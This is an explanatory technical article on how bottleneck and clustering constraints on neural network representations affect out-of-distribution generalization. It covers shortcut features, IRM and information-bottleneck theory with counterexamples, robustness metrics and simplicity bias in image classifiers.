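# How clustering and bottleneck constraints on representations change out-of-distribution generalization

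## The four constraints, and what counts as generalizing out of distribution

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction by passing numbers through a series of layers. The numbers that an inner layer computes and passes on are the network's representation of the input. In an ordinary network, the representation is a list of hundreds or thousands of real numbers, and none of them needs to mean anything to a person. Some researchers try to change this by training the network with a bottleneck, a layer that limits what can reach the prediction. The bottleneck may pass on a code from a short list, a set of named concepts, a compressed variable, or a comparison with stored examples.

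A limit of this kind also affects which features the network learns to use. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a classifier can get most of them right from the background alone. The bird's shape is a stable feature, because its relation to the label stays the same wherever the bird is photographed. The background is a shortcut feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it, or predicts the opposite label, once the data change. A layer that discards information might discard the background, or it might discard the bird's shape and keep the background, which is simpler to encode. Which one it discards matters most on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different distribution than the training data. Data from the same distribution are in-distribution.

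Below, $X$ stands for the input, $Y$ for the label and $Z$ for the representation.

### Four ways to constrain a representation

Vector quantization rounds the representation to the nearest entry in a finite list. van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, showed how to train such a layer inside a neural network. The encoder, meaning the layers before the bottleneck, computes a vector $z_e(x)$. The bottleneck holds a codebook of $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$ and passes on only the closest one:

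$$z_q(x) = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert_2 .$$

If a codebook has the entries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.1) both become (1, 0). Later layers therefore receive the same vector for both inputs.

Networks learn by following gradients, but the gradient through the rounding step is zero or undefined, because a tiny change in $z_e(x)$ usually doesn't change which code is nearest. The straight-through gradient works around this by copying the gradient at $z_q(x)$ unchanged to $z_e(x)$ on the backward pass, as if no rounding had taken place. The codebook then gets no gradient from the main loss, so van den Oord and his coauthors added two terms that together do something close to ordinary clustering. One pulls each code towards the encoder outputs that round to it, and the other, the commitment loss, keeps encoder outputs close to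 their codes.

With 512 codes, each code carries 9 bits. The 2017 model compressed a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels into a 32-by-32 grid of such codes, which takes about 43 times fewer bits than the original. On speech, it kept the words but changed the prosody. The training loss determines which information the codes keep, and a classifier uses a label loss instead of that model's reconstruction loss.

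A concept bottleneck model (CBM) puts human vocabulary in the middle. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revisited the old idea of predicting named concepts first and then predicting the label from those concepts only:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)),$$

where $g$ maps the input to $k$ concept values and $f$ maps those values to the label. For bird photographs they used 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and 200 species. For knee x-rays they used ten clinical variables, among them bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. A person can overwrite a wrong concept value at test time and watch the prediction change, which is called an intervention.

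Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. Independent training fits $f$ on the true concepts and $g$ on the images, and the two parts meet only at test time. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ on what $g$ actually predicts, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once, by minimizing

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

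where $L_Y$ penalizes wrong labels, $L_{C_j}$ penalizes a wrong value for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the model becomes an ordinary network; as it grows without limit the model approaches the sequential version. In the bird task, sequential and joint models hand $f$ a real-valued score for each concept and not a yes or a no. That leaves room for leakage, information about the label that passes through the concept layer without belonging to the named concepts.

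The information bottleneck works with no concepts and no codebook. It penalizes information as such. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits that knowing $A$ tells you about $B$, on average. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, start from the objective

$$\max \; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X),$$

which rewards a representation for predicting the label and charges it for everything it retains about the input. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so practical versions minimize a bound. In the notation of Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, the variational information bottleneck (VIB) and the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) differ in a single denominator:

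$$\text{VIB:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log q(y|z) + \beta \log \tfrac{p(z|x)}{q(z)}\Big] \qquad \text{CEB:}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log q(y|z) + e^{-\rho} \log \tfrac{p(z|x)}{q(z|y)}\Big]$$

Here the encoder $p(z|x)$ maps each input to a distribution over representations, $q(y|z)$ is the classifier, and $\beta$ and $\rho$ set the strength of the compression. VIB pulls every distribution towards one shared reference $q(z)$, so it penalizes even the information that identifies the class. *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) introduces CEB, which pulls each distribution towards a reference for its own class and penalizes only $I(X;Z|Y)$, the information about the input beyond its class. That makes CEB a clustering penalty. (Ordinary networks tend to form similarly tight classes late in training without any penalty, which is known as neural collapse.) Fischer's ideal representation satisfies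 $I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)$, meaning it retains exactly the information the label requires. He hypothesizes that models fail on adversarial and unfamiliar inputs because they retain too much information.

Telling ten equally common handwritten digits apart takes at least $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. Alemi and colleagues found that the error rate rose sharply once $\beta$ exceeded roughly 0.01, where the bottleneck let through fewer bits than that. Their best VIB model had an error rate of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the plain network. The best results came at roughly 10 to 100 bits, well above the theoretical minimum.

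Prototype networks classify by distance. In ProtoPNet, the model that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced, a convolutional network (CNN) turns an image into a grid of patch vectors, 7 by 7 in the bird experiments. Each class owns ten prototypes, which are learned vectors of the same size. For a prototype $p$, the network finds the patch $z$ closest to it and converts the distance into a similarity score,

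$$\max_{z} \; \log \frac{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite. The scores, each times a weight, add up to the evidence for each species. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 on a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 on one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

Two extra losses shape the space. With $P_y$ the prototypes of class $y$,

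$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p \in P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \lVert z - p \rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p \notin P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \lVert z - p \rVert^2 .$$

The clustering loss pulls at least one patch of each training image toward a prototype of the image's own class, and the separation loss pushes all the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. After this stage, the training procedure moves each prototype onto the nearest training-image patch from its class. This makes the model readable, because a person can look at that patch.

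### How much gets through, and what it means

People describe all four methods as interpretable or as bottlenecks, often as both. They limit different things.

| Constraint | What a person can inspect | Limit on the amount of information | Limit on its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector quantization | Which inputs share a code | Hard: at most $\log_2 K$ bits per code | None; the codes have no names |
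| Concept bottleneck | A value for each named concept | Weak: $k$ real numbers can hold a great deal | Partial: each unit must predict its concept but may carry more |
| Information bottleneck | Very little directly | Soft, set by $\beta$ or $\rho$ | None |
| Prototype network | The training patch behind each prototype, and the scores | Weak | Partial: the patch is visible, but not which property of it counts |

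Despite its name, a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) doesn't limit how much information each unit carries about the input. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training forces each unit to encode all of its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information too. In the worst case, a single real-valued unit could encode the whole image and still predict "black wings" perfectly. Their remedy adds an information bottleneck to each unit by penalizing $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information unit $j$ carries about the input beyond concept $j$. This limits both the amount of information in each unit and its meaning, while a standard CBM limits only the meaning, and only partly.

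A limit only on the amount of information has the opposite weakness. Encoding whether the background is water or land takes one bit, and so does encoding whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. A penalty on bits is therefore the same for both. Training can favor the bird over the background only if the bird predicts the training label better, and a good shortcut already predicts that label very well.

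Even when the stable feature predicts better, a trained model may also use other features. Korshunova and colleagues built a toy task with two numbers as input. The sign of the first always gives the label, and the sign of the second gives it 90% of the time, so a model needs only one bit about the first number. A simple VIB classifier still used the second number. Korshunova and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the approximations in the objective and the training algorithm, but don't determine which is responsible.

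Even a legible prototype can be a shortcut. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) note in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* that some ProtoPNet prototypes land on the background, and that the original method includes a pruning step to remove them. Because the constraint makes prototypes legible, a person who inspects them can notice the problem.

### Three kinds of shift

The term "out-of-distribution" is too broad to be useful by itself. The 2025 survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* applies it whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and test. Discussing constrained representations requires at least three separate categories.

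Correlation shift is a change in how a shortcut feature goes with the label, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned this into a number. Let $s$ be a feature that does not cause the label, with distribution $p$ in training and $q$ at test, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be the values of $s$ that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2} \int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(s)\,q(s)} \, \sum_y \big| p(y|s) - q(y|s) \big| \, ds .$$

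Suppose half the digits are red and half are green in both the training and test sets. In training, 90% of red digits have label 1 and 90% of green digits have label 0. At test, both figures drop to 10%. For each colour, the differences in label probability sum to 1.6 and the weight is 0.5, so $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Colored MNIST, a standard benchmark of tinted handwritten digits, works like this. Ye and colleagues measure diversity shift separately, using features that occur in only one of the two sets, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches.

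Corruption shift degrades the input, through noise, blur, fog or heavy JPEG compression, without changing the labels or reversing any correlation. In Ye and colleagues' terms, it looks mostly like diversity shift, since the noise patterns never occurred in training. A constraint can help here without changing which features the encoder uses. For example, if a little noise moves an encoder output from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.85, 0.2), the rounded code stays (1, 0), whether that code represents a beak or a lake.

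Transfer to new classes means reusing a frozen representation for labels that were absent in training. It is usually tested with a linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. The probe is a linear classifier trained on the representation at some layer of the frozen network. Strong compression limits this kind of transfer. A representation at Fischer's ideal point retains nothing that separates two images of the same training class, so if the training label was "dog", no probe can recover the breed.

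Papers call all three OOD generalization, and the more specific terms are not much clearer. "Covariate shift" usually means that $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y|X)$ does not. That definition covers both noise and switched backgrounds, as long as a waterbird on land is still a waterbird, yet these are the two cases that most need separating. "Semantic shift" means the arrival of unseen classes in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), but a change in a hidden nuisance, instruction or mechanism in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, uses "feature shift" for both new classes and drawings of familiar dogs. Because the name of a shift is often not enough to identify it, readers of a robustness claim have to check what changed in the data and what stayed fixed.

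Ye and colleagues compared fifteen training methods designed for OOD generalization with plain training, which only minimizes average error. On the four datasets where diversity shift dominated, only three of the fifteen ranked above plain training. Most methods beat plain training on at most one of the two kinds of shift, diversity or correlation. We therefore can't assume that a bottleneck that helps with blur also helps with backgrounds.

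### Finding out which feature a model uses

Accuracy on shifted data does not show which features a model relies on. Suppose a test set of bird photos has half its backgrounds switched. One classifier ignores backgrounds and identifies 75% of the birds in each half. Another identifies every bird on its usual background but only half of those on switched backgrounds. Both score 75% overall, and telling them apart requires manipulating the features.

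The most direct way to shift the distribution is to reverse a correlation. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a small two-class experiment in which colour agreed with the label with probability $p$ in training and $1-p$ at test. At $p = 0.98$, plain training reached about 99% accuracy on the training distribution and 14% under the reversal. Guessing would give 50%, so a score this far below chance is hard to explain unless the model relied on colour. The comparison model, which used shape alone, stayed near 85% in both settings, about 14 points below plain training on the training distribution.

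Randomizing one feature is a milder change, and its results are easier to interpret. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) replaced one feature in each test example with its value from another example, so that it no longer predicted the label, and left the rest unchanged. In a balanced two-class task, a fall in accuracy to 0.50 means the model depended entirely on that feature, and unchanged accuracy means the model ignored it. They placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either the digit or the vehicle was enough to predict the label. The networks relied on the digit alone. Randomizing the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while randomizing the vehicles had no effect. The test requires data in which one feature can be swapped without altering the others, which is why so much of the evidence comes from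 artificial images.

The third test sets two cues in conflict. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made the best-known version, a set of 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The score, called shape bias, is $n_s/(n_s+n_t)$, where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ is the number that match the texture. Networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, mostly classified these images by texture, and "CNNs are biased towards texture" became a common belief.

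Later work has undercut the test and, to a good extent, the belief. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. When they allowed ImageNet-trained CNNs to answer with any class they were trained on, not only those in the test, the average network identified the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. Most answers matched neither cue. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, used images without conflicting cues and suppressed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet50, a widely used CNN, kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 28% when they shuffled small patches to destroy local shape. A model can therefore favor texture when the cues conflict and still depend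 on shape in ordinary images. But shuffled images are also unlike anything in the training set, which may account for some of the loss. People kept 76% of their accuracy on the same images, so shuffling had not removed all the information needed to classify them.

Linear probes are a poor substitute for all of this because they show that a feature is present, but not whether the prediction depends on it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images with controlled shape, texture and colour, and trained probes on frozen layers. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network, which didn't use colour for anything. After training on shape, irrelevant features became harder to decode but could still be decoded above chance.

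### Comparing models fairly

More accurate models tend to be more accurate everywhere, shifted data included. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the trouble with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift; the other scores 90% and 76%. The second wins on shifted data and yet loses 14 points to the shift where the first loses 5. To separate robustness from general quality, they evaluated 204 ImageNet models and fitted a curve $\beta(\cdot)$ to the ordinary ones, which predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the compression weight above.) Effective robustness is the distance from that curve:

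$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually get 68% under shift, a model with the same standard accuracy that gets 75% under shift has an effective robustness of 7 percentage points.

Bottlenecks often lower standard accuracy, so they need this correction, but it can also overstate their benefit. A method can raise $\rho$ while making the model worse on every test. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy from applying the method to a given model. On one set of video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations gained 6.7 points of effective robustness on average, but the ResNet50 versions lost 8.5 points of shifted accuracy. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) makes the same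 distinction and describes an ideal model as one that scores high on both measures.

Effective robustness also depends on the shift and the baseline. In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023), a classifier built from an image generator had an effective robustness of 15 to 25% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet50 misclassified them, but no advantage on two other shifted test sets, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows that when models are trained on different data, the comparison depends on which model's in-distribution test set is used to measure standard accuracy.

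A fair test of a constraint compares the constrained model with a control model that differs only in that constraint. This is hard to do because the constrained model usually includes other changes too.

The most obvious confound is that a CBM trains on concept annotations that a standard network never gets. Koh and colleagues controlled for this with a network that predicted the bird attributes as a side task but did not use those predictions to classify the species. Its error rate was 16.2%, against 17.5% for the standard network and 19.9% for the joint bottleneck. The annotations improved accuracy but the bottleneck did not, at least in distribution. A study that compares a CBM only with a standard network can't separate the two effects.

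Pretraining data matter even more for robustness. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention they tested that helped across several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. If the constrained model starts from an encoder pretrained on more images than the encoder of the model it is compared with, the experiment mostly measures the effect of the extra images. The encoders also have to match, including their training recipe. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was removed, compared with 28% for one trained with a basic recipe.

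Tuning is the easiest to overlook. Every constraint adds a setting, such as codebook size, the weight on the concepts or compression strength, and each setting is another chance to find a version that happens to do well. The choice of data for selecting models also matters a lot. For Colored MNIST and a dataset of celebrity faces, Ye and colleagues selected models on data from the test distribution, so the selection already used information about the shift. Results can also depend on the random seed. Korshunova and colleagues trained each of their CEB models with ten different seeds and found that accuracy under a strong adversarial attack varied so much between seeds that they could not say whether the bottleneck helped.

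## Proofs and counterexamples: which feature does compression keep?

Whether compression removes a shortcut depends on how many bits the shortcut takes and how well it predicts the training labels. Researchers can calculate both exactly in small enough problems, and have used such problems to prove that an entropy penalty discards the shortcut under some conditions. They have also constructed cases where the same penalty keeps the shortcut and discards the stable feature.

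### Environments and invariance

Most of this theory assumes that the training data come from several environments, which are sets of examples collected under different conditions, such as photographs from different cameras. Only the shortcut's relation to the label varies between environments. If $R^e(f)$ is the error rate of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, the goal is to minimize the error in the worst environment, including environments absent from training:

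$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM), which uses the differences between environments to find the stable feature. IRM splits the predictor into an encoder $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$. It accepts only an encoder for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment:

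$$\min_{w,\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde w} R^e(\tilde w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e.$$

In their version of Colored MNIST, for example, the label records whether a digit is below five, but they flip a random 25% of the labels, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% at test. A classifier that uses only colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second. No single colour-only classifier is best in both, so IRM discards colour, even though colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

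IRM can reject colour here because the labels are noisy. In most datasets, people label a photograph by looking at the object, so the stable feature alone determines the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero et al., 2021) showed that IRM fails at classification in this case, and illustrated the failure with a two-feature example.

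In their example, the stable feature $X_{\text{st}}$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is equal to it. The shortcut $X_{\text{sc}}$ is also 0 or 1, and it agrees with the stable feature more than half the time, at a rate that differs between environments. A linear classifier predicts 1 when

$$w_{\text{st}} X_{\text{st}} + w_{\text{sc}} X_{\text{sc}} \;\ge\; \tfrac12 (w_{\text{st}} + w_{\text{sc}}).$$

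With weights of 1 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. The four possible inputs score 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the classifier gets all four right. Every other classifier with $w_{\text{st}} > |w_{\text{sc}}|$ does too. Since each of these is optimal in every environment, they all satisfy IRM's constraint, and collecting more environments rules out none of them.

The classifier with weights 1 and 0.5 fails when the shortcut takes a value it never took in training. If the shortcut is 2 and the stable feature is 0, the score is 1 and the prediction is wrong. Reversing the correlation does no harm, because it only changes how often each of the same four inputs occurs. More generally, Ahuja and colleagues prove that if every combination of stable and shortcut values at test also occurred in training, linear classifiers generalize under both plain training and IRM, even when they rely on the shortcut.

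### What an entropy penalty adds

The entropy $H(Z)$ of a representation is the average number of bits needed to record it. If the encoder is deterministic, $H(Z)$ equals $I(Z;X)$, the quantity that an information bottleneck penalizes. Ahuja and colleagues add this penalty to IRM. Their method, IB-IRM, selects the predictor whose representation has the lowest entropy among those that satisfy IRM's constraint and keep the average error below a threshold. IB-ERM drops IRM's constraint, so it amounts to plain training plus compression.

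Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time. The last column of the table applies the information bottleneck objective, $I(Z;Y) - \beta I(Z;X)$, to each possible representation.

| Representation | Entropy | Training error | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | 1 bit | 0% | $1 - \beta$ |
| Shortcut only | 1 bit | 10% | $0.53 - \beta$ |
| Both features | 1.47 bits | 0% | $1 - 1.47\beta$ |

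Recording both features takes 1 bit for the stable feature and another 0.47 bits for whether the shortcut agrees with it, but the extra 0.47 bits don't improve accuracy. Recording only the shortcut takes no fewer bits than recording only the stable feature, and the shortcut is wrong 10% of the time. The stable feature alone therefore scores highest for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

Ahuja and colleagues extend this to linear classifiers with any number of features. They prove that every solution of IB-ERM and IB-IRM generalizes, while plain training and IRM fail, under the following assumptions:

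- The stable features are bounded, and a gap separates the two classes.
- Every value of the stable features at test also occurred in training.
- In training, the shortcut is a linear function of the stable features plus noise with an average of zero.

The shortcut can take any value at test time. The third assumption explains why the penalty works. A classifier that puts weight on the shortcut also adds the shortcut's noise to its score, and independent noise raises entropy. Removing the noise leaves the training predictions unchanged, because if a linear score is on the correct side of the threshold for every value of the noise, it is also on the correct side at the noise's average value. The lowest-entropy solution therefore puts no weight on the shortcut.

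The second assumption is hard to remove. If a gap separates the two classes in training, many slightly tilted boundaries fit the data equally well. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can identify the true one, so every such algorithm fails in some environment where the stable features fall between the candidate boundaries. This holds for any amount of compression.

Compression also can't replace the invariance constraint when labels are noisy. In the Colored MNIST setup above, colour agrees with 85% of the training labels on average and carries 0.39 bits about the label, while shape agrees with 75% and carries 0.19 bits. Even if the encoder reduces shape to a single bit, so that both features incur the same entropy penalty, colour scores better on the bottleneck objective. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend using both the entropy penalty and the invariance constraint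 when nobody knows whether the stable feature fully determines the label. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) similarly selects the features with the smallest $I(X;Z)$ among those that satisfy the invariance constraint.

The experiments of Ahuja and colleagues agree with the theory in part. The table shows accuracy on shifted test data.

| Dataset | Plain training | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
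|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, clean labels (10 classes) | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Coloured digits, noisy labels (2 classes) | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO objects on coloured backgrounds | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

With clean labels, compression helped and IRM's constraint did little, but the constraint mattered more when labels were noisy. IB-ERM's 50.2% with noisy labels is no better than guessing, so the penalty reduced the network's reliance on colour without making it use shape well.

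On the clean digits, compression closed less than a third of the gap to a network trained on images whose colours had no relation to the label, which reached 99%. The noisy-label results come from settings tuned on data from the test distribution. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned on the training distribution instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 20%. The clean-digit results did not depend on this choice. The wildlife result comes from one test location and three random seeds.

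The clean-digit experiment also shows a gap between the theory and trained networks. In one of its two training environments, a tenth of the images had random colours, so every pairing of digit and colour occurred in training. An ideal learner like the one in the theorem would then need no penalty, but training without one reached only 60%.

### When the shortcut is the cheaper feature

Real shortcuts can take few bits to encode and still predict the label accurately, whereas the shortcut in the two-feature example can't do both because it is a noisy copy of the stable feature. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) notes that colour has lower entropy than digit shape in Colored MNIST, so a plain information bottleneck may retain the colour. In *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*,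 Deng and Jia (2022) constructed two examples in which even IB-IRM selects the shortcut.

In the first, the stable feature equals the shortcut plus noise, and the label is 1 when the stable feature is positive. (Deng and Jia also allow random label flips, which the table leaves out.)

| Environment | Shortcut | Stable feature | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −2 | −3 or −1, equally often | 0 |
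| Training 2 | 2 | 1 or 3, equally often | 1 |
| Test | 1 | −1 or 3, equally often | 0 or 1 |

The signs of the shortcut and the stable feature each predict every training label. IB-IRM's penalty sums the entropies measured within each environment. Within an environment, the shortcut never varies and has 0 bits of entropy, while the stable feature has two equally likely values and 1 bit. The penalty is therefore lower for a classifier that uses the shortcut. At test the shortcut is always 1, so this classifier always predicts 1 and gets half the labels wrong. Pooling the environments before measuring entropy wouldn't help, because the shortcut would then have 1 bit and the stable feature 2.

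The second example has a worse outcome because compression keeps the shortcut. The stable feature is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, which takes $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits, and its sign determines the label. The shortcut is −1 for label 0 and 1 for label 1 in the first training environment, and −0.5 and 0.5 in the second, so it takes 1 bit in each. Both features predict the training labels perfectly. The bottleneck objective is $1 - 2.58\beta$ for the stable feature and $1 - \beta$ for the shortcut, so it is higher for the shortcut at any positive $\beta$. At test, the shortcut is 1 for label 0 and −1 for label 1, and the classifier gets every label wrong.

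IRM's constraint doesn't help in either example, since "predict 1 if the shortcut is positive" is the best possible rule in both training environments. *Tackling Distribution Shifts* and *Invariant Information Bottleneck* both penalize $I(Y;D \mid Z)$, the information that the environment $D$ gives about the label $Y$ once the representation $Z$ is known. This penalty wouldn't help either. In the second example, the shortcut already determines the label, so the penalty is zero.

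Deng and Jia prove a general version, in which IB-IRM fails at any error threshold if a linear boundary on the shortcut features separates the training labels and these features have lower entropy than the stable ones in each environment. They argue that such separation is common in high-dimensional data such as images, where the labels from a few environments happen to separate along many directions.

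Both examples depend on a linear encoder. A linear encoder can rescale the six-valued stable feature but can't merge its values, so keeping that feature takes all 2.58 bits. A nonlinear encoder can pass on only the feature's sign, which takes 1 bit and still predicts every label. The shortcut's sign also takes 1 bit, so compression no longer favors either feature. No representation that predicts the labels perfectly can use fewer bits, because the label itself takes 1 bit. Keeping either sign therefore meets Fischer's criterion of retaining exactly the information the label requires.

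The two signs are equal on every training example, so entropy, like any other measure computed from the training distribution of representations and labels, has the same value for both. Telling them apart requires other information, such as new environments, knowledge of the features, or a preference for some encoders over others.

Nonlinearity weakens the positive result too. In the example of Ahuja and colleagues, the classifier with weights 1 and 0.5 gives a score with four possible values and 1.47 bits of entropy. If the encoder applies the threshold and passes on the resulting 0 or 1, the entropy falls to 1 bit, the same as for the stable feature alone, but the classifier still fails when the shortcut is 2. A vector-quantized layer with two codes could round the scores in the same way. A small codebook can therefore pass on a single bit that is correct on all the training data but still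 depends on the shortcut for unfamiliar inputs.

Deng and Jia propose fixing this with human labels. Their algorithm first runs IB-ERM and uses linear algebra to separate the directions of the input that the encoder uses from those it ignores. It then creates two artificial inputs, one with the used directions set to strongly negative values and one with them set to strongly positive values, leaving the rest unchanged. A person labels both. If the labels match, the used directions don't affect the true label and must be shortcuts, so the algorithm removes them and starts again with what remains. If the labels differ, it stops. Deng and Jia prove that this finds the stable features in their linear setting, even with a single training environment.

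On synthetic data modelled on the first counterexample, the algorithm had an average error of 0%, compared with 30 to 46% for IB-IRM and about 50% for IB-ERM. When a random rotation mixed the features, its average error rose to 10 to 20% because some runs failed. On coloured digits with noisy labels, it reached 60% accuracy, compared with 44% for IB-IRM and 10% for IB-ERM. Ahuja and colleagues had reported 68% for IB-IRM and 50% for IB-ERM on digits coloured with the same probabilities, so the results depend heavily on implementation and tuning.

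Outside such experiments, the main obstacle is labelling artificial inputs, because a person can label one only if it shows something recognizable. Changing the background of a bird photograph without changing the bird requires an editing tool that can already separate the two.

### Simplicity bias and the shortest description

When two features predict the labels equally well and take the same number of bits, training still uses one of them or a mixture. Neural networks tend to use the simpler one, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. A feature that separates the classes with one cut is simpler than one whose classes alternate in seven bands, which needs six.

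Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on data with one feature that separates the classes with a single cut and another that arranges them in three bands, puts nearly all its weight on the single-cut feature. This bias toward the simpler feature can also lower accuracy on test data from the training distribution. In one experiment, they gave networks a single-cut feature that could predict at most 95% of the labels, together with many seven-band features that each predicted all of them. The networks ignored the seven-band features and reached about 95% accuracy. When the single-cut feature was absent, the same networks learned the seven-band features from the same number of examples and reached 100%.

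Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this kind of preference as data compression. Suppose someone wants to send a list of labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. They can send a predictive model first and then only the corrections to its predictions. A complicated model takes more bits to send but leaves fewer corrections. For $N$ training examples, the best model on average is

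$$\hat p_N = \arg\min_p \Big[\, L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x\big) \Big],$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits that describe the model $p$. The second term is the cost of its imperfect predictions. $D_{\text{KL}}$ counts the extra bits per label that result from using the model's probabilities $p_x$ instead of the true ones $p^*_x$.

The model's description is counted once, while the total length of the corrections grows with the number of examples, so the best model can change as the dataset grows. Suppose a shortcut model takes 200 bits to describe and 0.8 bits of corrections per label, a stable-feature model takes 1,000 and 0.6, and a model that uses every available cue takes 9,000 and 0.2. The shortcut model has the shortest total length up to 4,000 examples, where it and the stable-feature model both take 3,400 bits. The stable-feature model is shortest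 from there to 20,000 examples, and the model that uses every cue is shortest beyond that.

Compression therefore keeps the stable feature only within a range of dataset sizes. Below that range, there are too few examples to justify the more complicated stable model. Above it, there are enough to justify learning complicated cues that identify the environment, such as marks left by a particular scanner, which may not be predictive in a new environment. There may also be no such range. If the model with every cue took only 1,500 bits to describe, the model with the shortest total description would change directly from the shortcut model to the model with every cue at about 2,200 examples.

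Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was below five. In the first experiment, colour predicted 75% of the labels and shape predicted all of them. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more.

The second experiment tested the upper end of the window. Shape predicted 85% of the labels. Colour matched the label in one environment and the opposite label in the other, so it was useful only in combination with the environment. A column of pixels at the edge of each image identified the environment by showing one of its 50 random patterns. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could combine them with the colour and predict every label. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell as the networks learned the patterns, so more training data beyond that point made them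 less robust.

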